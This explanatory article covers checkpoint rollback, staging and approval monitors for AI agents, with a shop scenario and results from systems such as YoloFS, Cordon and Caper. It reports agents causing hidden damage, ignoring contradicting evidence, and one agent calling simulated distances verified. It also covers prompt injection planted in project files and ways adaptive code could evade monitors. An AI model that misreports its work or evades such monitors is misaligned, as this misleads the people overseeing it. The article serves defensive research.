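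| Whole machine | Files, memory and running programs inside the sandbox | Anything outside the sandbox | E2B |

The fine print matters too. Hermes, for instance, skips files larger than 10 megabytes and by default keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project.

The researchers ran 347 tasks on each of the five products, 1,735 runs in all, and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run. In 67% of runs, the checkpoint left out something the rest of the task depended on, and after the restore that missing piece came back in a different version. This never happened on E2B, so the rate across the other four products was 84%.

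After a restore in Hermes and Cline, parts of the state often came from different moments. An agent might fix a file, test it and note in the conversation that the tests passed. If the user then restores the old file but keeps the conversation, the agent may submit the unfixed file without testing it again.

These percentages include any mismatch that could change a task's outcome, whether or not it caused damage. AI agents found and confirmed the mismatches, but a manual inspection put the agents' precision at 98.7%.

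### How YoloFS undoes a command

YoloFS, the experimental filesystem from Zhong and colleagues, sits between the agent and the real files. It keeps changed files in a separate store, labeled by number instead of name. A map records where the store holds the contents of each changed path, and a journal lists every change to the map.

Suppose the shop's code folder contains `orders.py`, `old_orders.py` and a folder called `pages`, and one command from the agent does four things:

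1. It empties `orders.py` and writes new code. YoloFS puts the new code in stored file 1 and points `orders.py` to it.
2. It deletes `old_orders.py`. YoloFS marks that path as absent.
3. It renames `orders.py` to `old_orders.py`. YoloFS points `old_orders.py` to stored file 1 and marks `orders.py` as absent.
4. It renames `pages` to `site`. YoloFS points `site` to the real `pages` folder and marks `pages` as absent.

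The agent now sees `old_orders.py`, with the new code in it, and `site`. The original files and folder on the disk are unchanged. The renames copied nothing, whereas some older staging systems copy the whole file to rename it.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the next command edits one of those files, YoloFS stores the new version separately instead of overwriting the earlier one.

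Suppose the second command runs a code formatter that also deletes the shop's documentation. The agent sees the deletions in the list of changes and asks to go back to the marker before that command. YoloFS replays the journal up to the marker to rebuild the map as it was then. The documentation reappears because it was still on the disk. The journal keeps the abandoned command, so the agent can return to it if going back was a mistake, and the user can see what happened.

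Going back to a marker also undoes every later command, good or bad.

These changes remain provisional until the user commits them, which applies the map to the real files, or aborts the session, which discards them. The agent can do neither, because its commands run in an environment where YoloFS is the entire filesystem, and the operating system's kernel rejects requests from that environment to commit changes or alter the access rules. Without this restriction, an agent that mistook a harmful deletion for an intended one would commit it.

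### What agents noticed in the YoloFS tests

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged the project. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and didn't tell the agent to look for damage. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other one. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11.

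Two of those eight involved compiled programs whose source code the agent didn't have. In one, a tool that was supposed to check the code for errors deleted two files. The agent could tell that this was unusual for such a tool without understanding the program, and it rolled back to the earlier state.

In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent noticed the deletion but considered it normal. In the other two, a script or program reset configuration files, and the agent assumed the new contents were expected. The changes were still uncommitted, so a user could have rejected them in all three tasks. But the test used a program in place of a user, so it can't show how many people would have rejected them.

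The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to spot. In a separate speed test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files. YoloFS added only 3.5 seconds to the whole job, but no user would read a list of that many files.

YoloFS also covers only files, so it couldn't hold back the clean-up script's 412 emails.

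### Rollback depends on noticing the fault

A snapshot helps only if someone decides to restore it. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that no response ever removed the faulty state. In 68 of the runs (72%), something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed, but they acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

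When agents did respond, they usually tried again or changed the plan. Four responses removed part of the faulty state. More often, the agent chose a different next step but kept the false belief that caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the remaining four, the error had spread to shared state that restoring the agent wouldn't have fixed. Errors typically started about a fifth of the way into a run, so the useful snapshot is often an old one.

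Claude did all the annotation, and nobody has checked how far human annotators would agree with it. In runs that already had human labels, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label 59% of the time, though the two labels don't measure quite the same thing. The researchers also didn't rerun anything, so 35 is a judgement about what would have helped. Even so, a restore can't fix bad instructions. If the shop's owner never tells the agent to spare pre-orders, the agent may delete them again after every restore.

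Like injected text, a mistaken note in the agent's memory (for example, that pre-orders count as stale) remains if the owner restores only the order table. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving memories than on recovering from bad ones.

Without rollback, an agent has to repair its mistakes using its ordinary tools, and agents do this badly. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated customer service and app tasks, and had other models take over right after each one. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% with a repair plan. Telling models that an error had happened, or even where, made almost no difference for most of them. Some errors could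 not be fixed, but even for those with a known fix, the best rate with a plan was only 54% in the two sets of tasks that GPT-6.1-sol attempted.

An agent could finish its task without undoing the damage. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, and in some of them a duplicate payment remained. An owner who checks only whether the agent finished its work would miss the remaining errors.

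Rollback can improve an agent's odds of completing a task. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the conversation and the project files together before each of the model's decisions. An agent that gets stuck can restore both to an earlier point and keep a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. In another test, they continued 50 stuck runs twice from the same state, once with AgentRewind and once with an agent that could only carry on. AgentRewind rescued 15 of the runs, compared with four for the other agent.

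Each part of the method mattered:

| What the agent could restore | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2% |
| Conversation and files, with a note | 87.8% |
| Files, with a note, but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Conversation and files, without a note | 51.2% |
| Conversation, with a note, but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was much worse than restoring nothing, probably because the agent then worked from a description that no longer matched the files. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in existing products.

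The large gain partly reflects the choice of tasks. Zhuang and colleagues built them around shared files, where one step could spoil another, and many involved operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On an existing set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. An automatic checker also made failures easier to detect by showing the agent which requirement it had failed. The shop's agent would have no such checker unless the owner built one, such as an alarm that goes off whenever a paid order disappears.

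The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) instead reminds the agent at every step that it can abandon its current path and roll back if it gives a reason. This may help an agent that suspects a problem, but a reminder may not be enough, since many of the agents in Wang and colleagues' study already had evidence of the problem.

### How restoring can cause harm

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint also erases its memory of what it did afterward. If it paid a supplier then, the payment still stands, but the agent has no record of it.

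Payment services have a standard protection against duplicate payments. The program attaches a unique reference to each payment and reuses it for any retry, and the service ignores a reference it has already received. This works for ordinary programs, which can save a request and resend it unchanged. A restored agent writes the request again, possibly with a different reference. Even at the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable, small rounding differences in the hardware can change what it writes. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends Bob $500 and then crashes. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and it tries again with a new reference. The bank accepts this as a second payment, and Bob ends up with $1,000.

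Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running on Qwen3-32B, another company's model, and a simulated bank that rejected duplicate references. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. The researchers had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the result shows that the duplicate check fails in this situation but doesn't measure how often the situation arises.

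Restoring state can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. In two further attempts, a simulated service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it a second time. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

The researchers also surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and products, including LangGraph, Claude Code and Cursor. They found user complaints about the side effects of tool calls in all of them, and none guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. Google warns in its framework's documentation that going back to an earlier state doesn't undo external effects. Because the survey relies on user complaints, some of them about calls that ran twice without any restore, it shows that the weakness is widespread but not how often restores cause duplicates.

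Recording each action more promptly doesn't solve the problem. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the agent acted first and recorded afterwards, the restore went wrong in 90 cases, because the agent could repeat something it had already done. When it recorded first, the restore went wrong in 93, because the agent could skip something it had never done. Neither order is safe, though these failure rates don't apply to ordinary crashes because the interruption always came at the worst moment.

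Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call meant the same as an old one, the agent would get the old response and the new call wouldn't run. If it differed, for example by naming another recipient, the system would block it until someone explicitly chose to start a new branch. The researchers haven't built this, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call.

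For an agent with narrow tools, a simpler option needs no second model. The shop's refund tool could build the payment reference itself from the order number, so two refunds for order 1182 would always carry the same reference, whatever the agent wrote. The payment service would reject the duplicate, provided it keeps old references for long enough. The owner would have to approve the occasional genuine second refund by hand.

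### A restore drill

Backups don't guarantee full recovery. In January 2017, the code-hosting company GitLab (2017) permanently lost more than six hours of changes to its database. It estimated that this affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. GitLab now tests its restore procedures regularly and automatically restores and validates its backups.

Ratnapala (2022), in *How Can We Make Data Integrity Easy?*, a talk by a Google engineer, repeats an old saying in the field that people need restores rather than backups, and recovery rather than restores. For the shop, recovery means that customers can order again and the right parcels go out. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging a test by whether the data is intact, how long recovery took, and how much recent data was lost. An agent adds a few things to check, such as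 whether it repeats its own actions. The shop's owner could run this drill on a copy of the shop, with test accounts for email and payments:

1. **Set the limits.** Decide beforehand how much recent data the shop can afford to lose and how long it can stay closed, such as one hour of orders and half a day.
2. **Do some known damage.** Take a snapshot, then have the agent edit a page, delete ten orders, overwrite a large file, save a note to its memory, send a test email and refund a test order. Add two new orders afterwards, as customers would.
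3. **See who notices.** Don't announce the damage. Measure how long it takes for a person or an alarm to spot it, and check that the system keeps snapshots for longer than that.
4. **Restore without the agent.** Use only the instructions and passwords that would still be available if the agent's machine and everything it can reach were gone.
5. **Check the data.** Compare the restored orders and files with a list made before the damage. Include large files and any that Git ignores, and make sure that the two new orders survived.
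6. **Check that everything matches.** The files, the database, the running programs, the conversation and the agent's memory should all come from the same moment, apart from the new orders and a record of what the agent did outside the shop.
7. **Restart the agent.** Give it the same task and see whether it sends the email or makes the refund again. If it does, fix the tools before relying on rollback.
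8. **Place an order.** Go through the shop as a customer would, from the order page to the confirmation email.
9. **Compare the results with the limits.** Write down the recovery time and the data lost, and repeat the drill whenever the database's structure, the agent's tools or the backup system changes.

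## Holding effects back until they have been checked

Restoring a snapshot can bring back the shop's deleted orders, but only after someone notices the loss, and it can't recall the 412 emails. Staging could avoid both problems by running the agent's action but keeping its effects provisional until a person or program has checked them. If they are rejected, nothing outside the system needs repair.

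### The output commit problem

Designers of crash-tolerant systems faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. Such a system periodically saves its state and returns to a saved state after a crash, but the people and devices it deals with can't go back with it. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) gives the examples of a printer, which can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out. The system must therefore make sure, before it sends any output, that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later, which is known as the output commit problem.

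Suppose the shop's agent cancels an order and emails the customer, and the server then crashes and restarts from a copy made before the cancellation. The order is active again, but the customer believes it is cancelled. To prevent this, the shop's system must save the cancellation permanently before it releases the email. This delays the email, and Elnozahy and colleagues treat the wait between issuing an output and releasing it as one of the main overheads of recovery.

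Agents make the problem harder. The survey covers only programs that stop when they fail, but an agent can carry on for hours after a mistake and produce wrong outputs. Its outputs therefore have to wait for a check as well as for a safe copy, and the check could take all day if a busy shop owner has to do it.

### Open transactions and sagas

Databases can already hold changes back by grouping them in a transaction. Either all the changes take effect or none do, and the database can discard them until the transaction commits. Patil and colleagues used transactions in GoEX, their 2024 system for running actions written by a language model. In one of its two database modes, the model's changes stay in an open transaction until the user commits them or rolls them back. This guarantees that undo works, but other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. In the other mode, the changes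 commit at once, and a model writes a reverse operation in case the user wants to undo them. This avoids the wait, but the reverse operation may be wrong. GoEX tests it beforehand on a small imitation of the database, which a model also writes.

The longer a transaction stays open, the longer it can block other work. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction commits separately, and other work can run in between. If the sequence can't be completed, the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already committed.

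The shop's agent could restock through a saga in which it reserves goods with a supplier, books a courier and then pays. If the payment fails, the system cancels the courier and the reservation. A saga suits this job because each step needs a real answer from another company, and a courier can't confirm a booking that is still waiting in the shop's outbox. But outsiders see every step as soon as it commits, and some steps have no adequate compensation, such as an email that reveals a customer's address. The owner should hold those steps back and use a saga only where the compensation is acceptable. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar mixture for agents, in which a task commits only if it meets its conditions, and otherwise the system rolls back or compensates for the agent's actions.

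### What a monitor gains by withholding actions

A monitor that can withhold actions can enforce rules that a monitor limited to stopping the program can't. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) proved this for a simple model in which a program produces a finite sequence of actions and a policy classifies each sequence as acceptable or unacceptable. The monitor sits between the program and the outside world. The actions it lets through must obey the policy, and if the program was already obeying the policy, the monitor must not change the meaning of the program's actions.

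The simplest monitor in the paper, a truncation automaton, either lets an action through or halts the program. An edit automaton can also suppress an action and insert others, including actions it suppressed earlier. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate the difference with a market where customers must both take apples and pay for them, in either order. If a customer takes apples before paying, a truncation automaton must either halt, which would ruin an honest purchase, or let the action through, which would permit theft if the payment never came. An edit automaton withholds the action until the customer pays, then releases it together with the payment.

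The edit automaton can enforce every policy in the model the same way, by withholding all actions until the sequence so far obeys the policy and then releasing them. Monitors that can only halt the agent can enforce only safety properties, with minor exceptions. A policy is a safety property if, once a sequence of actions breaks it, no further actions can fix the violation. "Never read the password file" is a safety property, but "Refund every paid order you cancel" isn't, because the refund can follow the cancellation.

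The proof assumes that the monitor can tell whether a sequence obeys the policy. That is easy for refunds but hard for a policy such as "do only what the owner wants". The proof also assumes that the program can continue while its actions wait. Ligatti and colleagues proved that the advantage disappears if the monitor must release each valid action before it considers the next, at least for programs that may attempt any actions in any order. They note that interactive programs usually need their actions released this way, because these programs can't continue until an action returns a value.

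An agent is an interactive program in this sense, since the model reads each result before choosing its next call. Staging therefore has to supply a usable result while the real effect is held back. The system can change a private copy of a file and let the agent read that copy, or it can report that an email is in the outbox. But it can't make up a supplier's price or a bank's confirmation, so an agent that needs one of these must stop and wait or let the effect commit.

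### Cordon

Chen and colleagues built Cordon to hold back the effects of an entire task. Their main example is the agent that summarises logs containing a secret key and drafts a message for the team's Slack channel. Cordon intercepts the tool calls and handles the task in three phases:

1. In the prepare phase, the agent works normally, but its file changes go into a shadow copy of the workspace and its Slack message goes into an outbox. The agent can read its own provisional files, while everyone else still has the old ones. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce which others, in this case from the log to the summary and from the summary to the message.
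2. In the validate phase, Cordon checks everything together against the user's current request, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. One rule forbids any path from a secret to an outside destination that nobody has authorised to receive it. The path from the log to Slack breaks this rule unless someone has given that authorisation.
3. In the final phase, Cordon commits or aborts. If the check fails, it cancels the message, discards the file changes and keeps a record of the decision. If the check succeeds, it copies the changes to the real workspace and releases the message.

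The condition for committing a task *T* is:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Cordon may commit only if the task is valid under the current constraints *C*, its external effects *E* are still being held back, and the system can still restore the files that the agent wrote (*W*) or deleted (*D*).

A summary can leak a secret without repeating it, so Cordon treats anything derived from the log as potentially secret. This caution also applies to summaries that contain nothing secret, which someone might then have to approve by hand.

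Cordon can't take back a message after releasing it, but it tries to avoid sending it twice. Each message has a unique reference. After a crash, Cordon resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't go through. Otherwise, it leaves the case for review or compensation. This addresses the duplicate payments a restored agent can make, if those payments go through Cordon.

Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows, compared with 14 for the imitations of existing defences, because it used evidence that they lacked. In one workflow, an agent investigating a checkout fault ran a routine-looking helper command that also changed a settings file for remote logins. A check on the tool call could examine only a setup note and the helper command, but Cordon could examine the pending change to the file. In another, a clean-up command deleted a large number of files inside its permitted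 folder. A sandbox would have allowed this, but Cordon limited how many files a task could delete.

Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the imitations, which favoured Cordon. Cordon completed about as many ordinary benchmark tasks as an unprotected agent, which suggests that it doesn't block too much, but Chen and colleagues didn't report a false-block rate.

A separate test of rollback had less room for this kind of bias. The researchers ran five scripted failures three times each and checked whether work could continue after the rollback. It could in all 15 trials with Cordon, but in none with Git's reset command alone, because Git left behind files it wasn't tracking. Removing those files as well let work continue in 12 trials. The other three failed because Git hadn't restored the files' permissions.

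Cordon's guarantees apply only to tools whose effects it can observe. If a plug-in doesn't declare what it changes, Cordon either rejects the call or records that an effect has left its control.

### Caper

Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues introduced in *Shall We Approve?*, makes a decision after every shell command instead of once per task. In one recorded run, the agent wanted to use a script that came with the project and was supposed to check its dependencies, meaning the other software it relies on. Nothing in the request or the command suggested any danger. Caper handled it as follows:

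1. It took a snapshot of the agent's container, which had no network connection.
2. It ran the script in the container and recorded the script's requests to the operating system, but didn't yet show the agent the output. The script read a file of passwords and tried to contact outside addresses, which failed.
3. It condensed the 165-kilobyte recording into a 3.4-kilobyte report. The report listed the password file, the output and the attempted connections, and noted that no files had changed. Caper doesn't copy the secrets themselves into these reports.
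4. It gave the report to a second model, the approver, along with the user's request, the conversation and the command. The approver blocked the script because it had gone beyond checking dependencies.
5. It restored the snapshot and told the agent why, so that the agent could look for a safer method.

When the approver allows a command, Caper keeps the container as the command left it and passes the output to the agent. The command runs only once, so the effects that remain are the ones the approver accepted. If the command were rehearsed on a copy, it would have to run again on the real system, where it might behave differently. Withholding the output until approval also lets the approver keep a password printed on the screen out of the agent's conversation.

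### How much harm got through

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on the 102 hidden-damage tasks, in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and on a broader benchmark. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains 716 tasks set in realistic project folders. In some, an attacker has planted instructions in the files. In others there is no attacker, but the agent may choose a needlessly dangerous method, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the rest, the request sounds reasonable, but something in the folder, such as a warning in the project's notes, shows that it is unsafe.

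Wu and colleagues used the 682 SABER tasks that need only a shell. They also corrected SABER's scoring, which had sometimes counted writing a script as running it. The correction lowered every system's harm rate, and Caper had the lowest rate either way. The same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did the work in every row of this table:

| Protection | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-damage tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
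|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | None |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same harness, agent and judge model. On hidden damage, replacing auto mode's approval step with Caper cut the harm rate from 62.7% to 6.9%. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and blocked the same share of their safe twins, so its decisions didn't distinguish between the two.

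The improvement on SABER was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The effect was probably smaller because many SABER tasks depend on whether an action is appropriate rather than on what it does. If an approver doesn't recognise that resetting a database is excessive, it may still approve the action after seeing a report that the database was reset.

The choice of agent mattered about as much as the choice of protection. With no protection, the older model DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of SABER tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 19.7%. Hu and colleagues had earlier found that even the best of 13 models had a rate above 54%.

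### Why undoing afterwards fell short

YoloFS shows the agent what each command changed and lets it roll back the changes. On the hidden-damage tasks, this halved the harm. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 runs, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. Rollback nearly always worked when the agent used it, but the agent often saw no reason to undo a command it had just chosen. Caper requires a separate model to decide whether to roll back before the agent can continue.

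On SABER, the harm rate was slightly higher with YoloFS than with no protection. Wu and colleagues attribute this to stolen credentials, which nobody can take back after the agent has sent them. But an unprotected agent leaks credentials too, so this doesn't explain a higher rate. The breakdown by type of harm doesn't fit the explanation either. Information leaks were a little less common with YoloFS than without it (23.9% compared with 27.2%), while file destruction, which undo should be good at reversing, was much more common (27.7% compared with 14.9%).

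The difference between YoloFS and no protection may be due to chance. With YoloFS, 123 of 580 runs were harmful (95% confidence interval 18.1–24.7%), compared with 114 of 580 without protection (16.6–23.1%). These intervals largely overlap. YoloFS also ran inside Claude Code, while the unprotected agent ran in SABER's own simpler harness. Nobody reviewed the staged files at the end, although YoloFS relies on a user to do so. The result suggests that letting an agent undo its own commands didn't help on SABER, but not that it caused harm.

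Holding effects back helped with leaks. With Caper, only 4.3% of SABER's information-leak tasks ended in harm, because a container without a network connection gives the approver time to refuse before any data leaves.

### Observed and predicted effects

Having a capable model read the code and predict what it will do is less trouble than running every command in a sealed container. But in the tests by Wu and colleagues, an approver given predictions blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1.0% for one given a report of observed effects. Harm was only a few percentage points lower with predictions, at 3.9% compared with 7.8%.

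The difference arises because a prediction describes only what the code will probably do, so the approver still has to worry about what it missed. A report on a safe twin lists the changes the user requested and no damage, which gives the approver a reason to allow it. When the tool was a compiled program, the predicting model couldn't read it, and the approver blocked every safe twin. The harm rate with predictions is probably low largely because the approver refused most actions.

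The report should include the text of the changes, which helps catch harmful overwrites. When the researchers removed that text and left only the names and sizes of the changed files, the number of harmful overwrites that got through rose from three to ten. The number of harmful deletions that got through hardly changed, falling from five to four, because a missing file is obvious from a list while an overwritten one looks like an ordinary edit.

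Good evidence also doesn't make up for an approver's poor judgment. With a weaker model as approver, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The model had been stopping some damage only because it blocked so many actions, and the report made it block fewer without making it better at spotting damage.

Oddly, the main approver did best when it received only the command and the report, without the request or the conversation. In that setup, it let through one harmful task and blocked none of the matched safe tasks. This result probably applies only to the benchmark, where the damage is never related to the request. In ordinary work, a user may well want the agent to delete a folder, and an approver can't determine that without the request.

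An agent could still finish its task after a block. In the database task where `make migrate` also dropped three tables, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the migration that the user needed.

### Limits of the evidence

Wu and colleagues ran each system only once on each task. Because results vary from run to run, gaps of a few percentage points might disappear if the tests were repeated, but the gap between 62.7% and 6.9% is far too large to be chance.

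More seriously, neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about Caper and adapts to it. Harmful code might run harmlessly while it is being monitored, delay its damage, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Cordon is better suited to catching damage spread over several steps because it evaluates the whole task, but its tests didn't include an adaptive attacker either.

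Caper can also hold back only local effects. If a command could reach the network, it could send an email before the approver had read the report. Wu and colleagues therefore disconnected the container from the network, so commands that need it fail and the approver never learns what they would have done next. They suggest sending the traffic to a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder. Downloads are less of a problem because a rollback removes them from the container. Caper reviews only shell commands, so it leaves edits made with the agent's own file tools to the harness.

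The shop's clean-up script would run into several of these limits. In Caper's container, its attempts to reach the mail server would fail but appear in the report, so the approver would finally have evidence of the emails. If the container also held a copy of the order database, the report would show that the database had shrunk. It would probably not show that 30 of the deleted orders were paid pre-orders, because Caper describes changes to files, not to the orders stored in them.

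### Staging the shop's cancellations

The owner can get a more useful check by building staging into the two tools outside the sandbox. The database tool would mark an order for cancellation instead of deleting it, and the email tool would hold messages in an outbox. When the agent finishes, an ordinary program could check that no marked order is paid and that every waiting email belongs to a marked order. This program would catch the 30 pre-orders without using a model. The owner could also ask to review any batch of more than, say, 50 cancellations.

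If the batch waits overnight for that review, a customer may pay in the meantime. The check was correct, but the situation changed before the action, which programmers call a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that not every change matters. In their example, an agent is about to release a data snapshot that has passed its checks. An audit note and a failed validation would each give the snapshot a new version number, but only the failed validation may make the release unsafe. A guard that compares only version numbers blocks the release in both cases.

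At the shop, a guard like that would reject a cancellation because the customer had corrected a phone number. It would be better for the database tool to recheck that the order is unpaid in the same transaction that deletes it. After the transaction commits, the email tool can write to the customers whose orders were deleted and drop the other messages from the outbox.

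## Measuring what each protection costs

Holding the shop's cancellations overnight protects the paid pre-orders, but every customer with a truly stale order also waits until morning to hear about it. The expected-harm formula leaves out costs like this, so an operator has to measure them separately:

| Cost | What to count | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks no longer completed | Tasks finished correctly, with and without the protection | The order page stays slow because the agent couldn't download an update |
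| Harmless work blocked | Harmless actions refused, and how often the agent finds another way | The database tool refuses to cancel a stale order |
| Delay | Time per task, with any wait for a person listed separately | Cancellation emails go out the next day |
| Computing cost | The price of the agent and any screening model, per task | A second model reads every command |
| Human attention | Prompts per session and minutes spent on them | The owner reads through 412 cancellations |
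| Access the agent never gets | Jobs that nobody gives the agent because the boundary rules them out | The agent can't answer unusual questions, because its emails follow a template |

The last cost is easy to overlook, because a job that nobody assigns never shows up as a failure.

### Comparing like with like

To isolate a protection's effect, an operator has to run the same agent on the same tasks in the same harness, with and without the protection. Wu and colleagues report one such comparison. In SABER's own simple harness, their agent safely completed 57.4% of tasks with no approval step and 48.6% with Caper. Safe completion means finishing the task without causing the harm it tests for.

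Caper therefore lowered the share of safe completions by 8.8 percentage points and the share of harmful runs by 13 points. Instead, the agent declined or stopped to ask in 19.1% of runs, up from 9.1%, and about 26% of runs ended unfinished, with no harm and no refusal, up from about 14%. An owner would probably mind the unfinished runs more, because an agent that refuses at least explains what went wrong.

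The same study ran three protections inside Claude Code:

| Protection inside Claude Code | Safely completed | 95% confidence interval | Declined or stopped to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | 54.1% | 50.1–58.2% | 14.1% |
| Caper | 45.5% | 41.5–49.6% | 20.7% |
| Auto mode | 44.0% | 40.0–48.0% | 18.3% |

Auto mode's 44.0% is 13.4 points below the 57.4% without approval, but the two runs used different harnesses. The run without approval used SABER's, which gives the agent a single shell tool and at most 60 steps, while auto mode ran in Claude Code, which has its own tools and instructions. Wu and colleagues didn't run Claude Code without any protection, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from auto mode and how much from the harness.

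YoloFS is the nearest substitute for a baseline because it never blocks a command. Auto mode scores about 10 points lower than YoloFS, and Caper about 9 points lower. These gaps only approximate the effect of each protection, since YoloFS also changes the agent's behaviour by listing the effects of each command and offering to undo them. The difference between Caper and auto mode could easily be due to chance.

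SABER is also a poor measure of how much protection interferes with ordinary work, because every task in it contains a trap. In about a third of the tasks, the request itself is dangerous and the agent should refuse it. On the hidden-damage tasks, the agent safely completed 17.6% without approval and 60.8% with Caper. The rate rose because when Caper blocked an action and gave a reason, the agent often found a safer way to do the job.

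Chen and colleagues tested their agent on ordinary work with and without Cordon. It completed 90.0% of a set of customer-service tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. It completed 100% of a set of command-line tasks either way, which suggests that those tasks were too easy to reveal a small loss in performance.

The shop's owner could try the same comparison on 50 old jobs, but each completion rate would be uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, too uncertain to reveal a loss the size of Caper's. Comparing the two runs job by job is better. If eight jobs succeed only without the protection and one succeeds only with it, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time.

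### Delay and computing cost

Caper's approver takes a median of 3.2 seconds per command. Running the command in a container adds about half a second if the approver allows it and 1.5 seconds if it doesn't. A SABER task needed about ten approvals, so the total delay is roughly 40 seconds per task. Almost all of this is the basic delay of querying a model, since the same approver took 3.3 seconds even when it had no report of the command's effects to read.

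The agent cost 0.6 cents per task without approval and 1.9 cents with Caper, including 1.4 cents for the approver. Caper therefore tripled the cost, but added little more than a cent per task. The ratio is high partly because the agent was a cheap model, and the same approver would add proportionally less to the cost of an expensive one. Wu and colleagues put auto mode at no more than 5.9 cents per task with the same models, but that ceiling ignores the discount that providers give for text a model has recently processed. Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the classifier in August 2026 and now bears that cost itself.

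Qwen3Guard, a small safety model, is a faster screen. It answered in about 0.3 seconds but blocked none of the commands in the hidden-damage tests.

In a test of 45 risky workflows, Cordon cut the average task time by 24.6–27.9%, not counting the wait for approval. It saved time by stopping many of the workflows before the agent made further calls to the model. Harmless tasks offer no such saving, so on ordinary work Cordon's own processing, which took up 22–23% of the running time in the test, would probably add delay. Cordon also copies the project before running a command, so commands start more slowly in large projects.

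Including the wait for approval changes the result:

| How approval requests were answered | Average task time | Change from no protection |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.6 seconds | |
| All approved | 31.4 seconds | +22.7% |
| Some approved, some rejected | 31.1 seconds | +21.8% |
| Risky tasks rejected | 23.6 seconds | −7.5% |

When every request was approved, waiting took up about 12 seconds of the average task. A shop owner who answers the next morning would add hours, and better software wouldn't shorten that delay.

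### What a sandbox prevents

A sandbox adds little delay to each command. Its main drawback is that it blocks some of the agent's work, such as downloading a package, running a test that contacts a server, or saving build output outside the permitted folder.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, measured this loss on 23 coding tasks in six harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. They planted an attack in each task, then switched one restriction on or off while keeping the task, the attack, the harness and the model the same. They ran each combination ten times. Separate checks recorded how much of the real task the agent had done and how much of the attack had succeeded:

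| Restriction | Task checks passed without it | Task checks passed with it | Attack checks successful without it | Attack checks successful with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 90.9% | 66.4% | 57.1% | 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% | 35.8% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| A model reviews permission requests | 95.4% | 77.1% | 95.6% | 29.2% |
| List of allowed commands | 99.2% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 50.0% |
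| Limits on which files it can reach | 81.6% | 81.9% | 95.0% | 46.9% |
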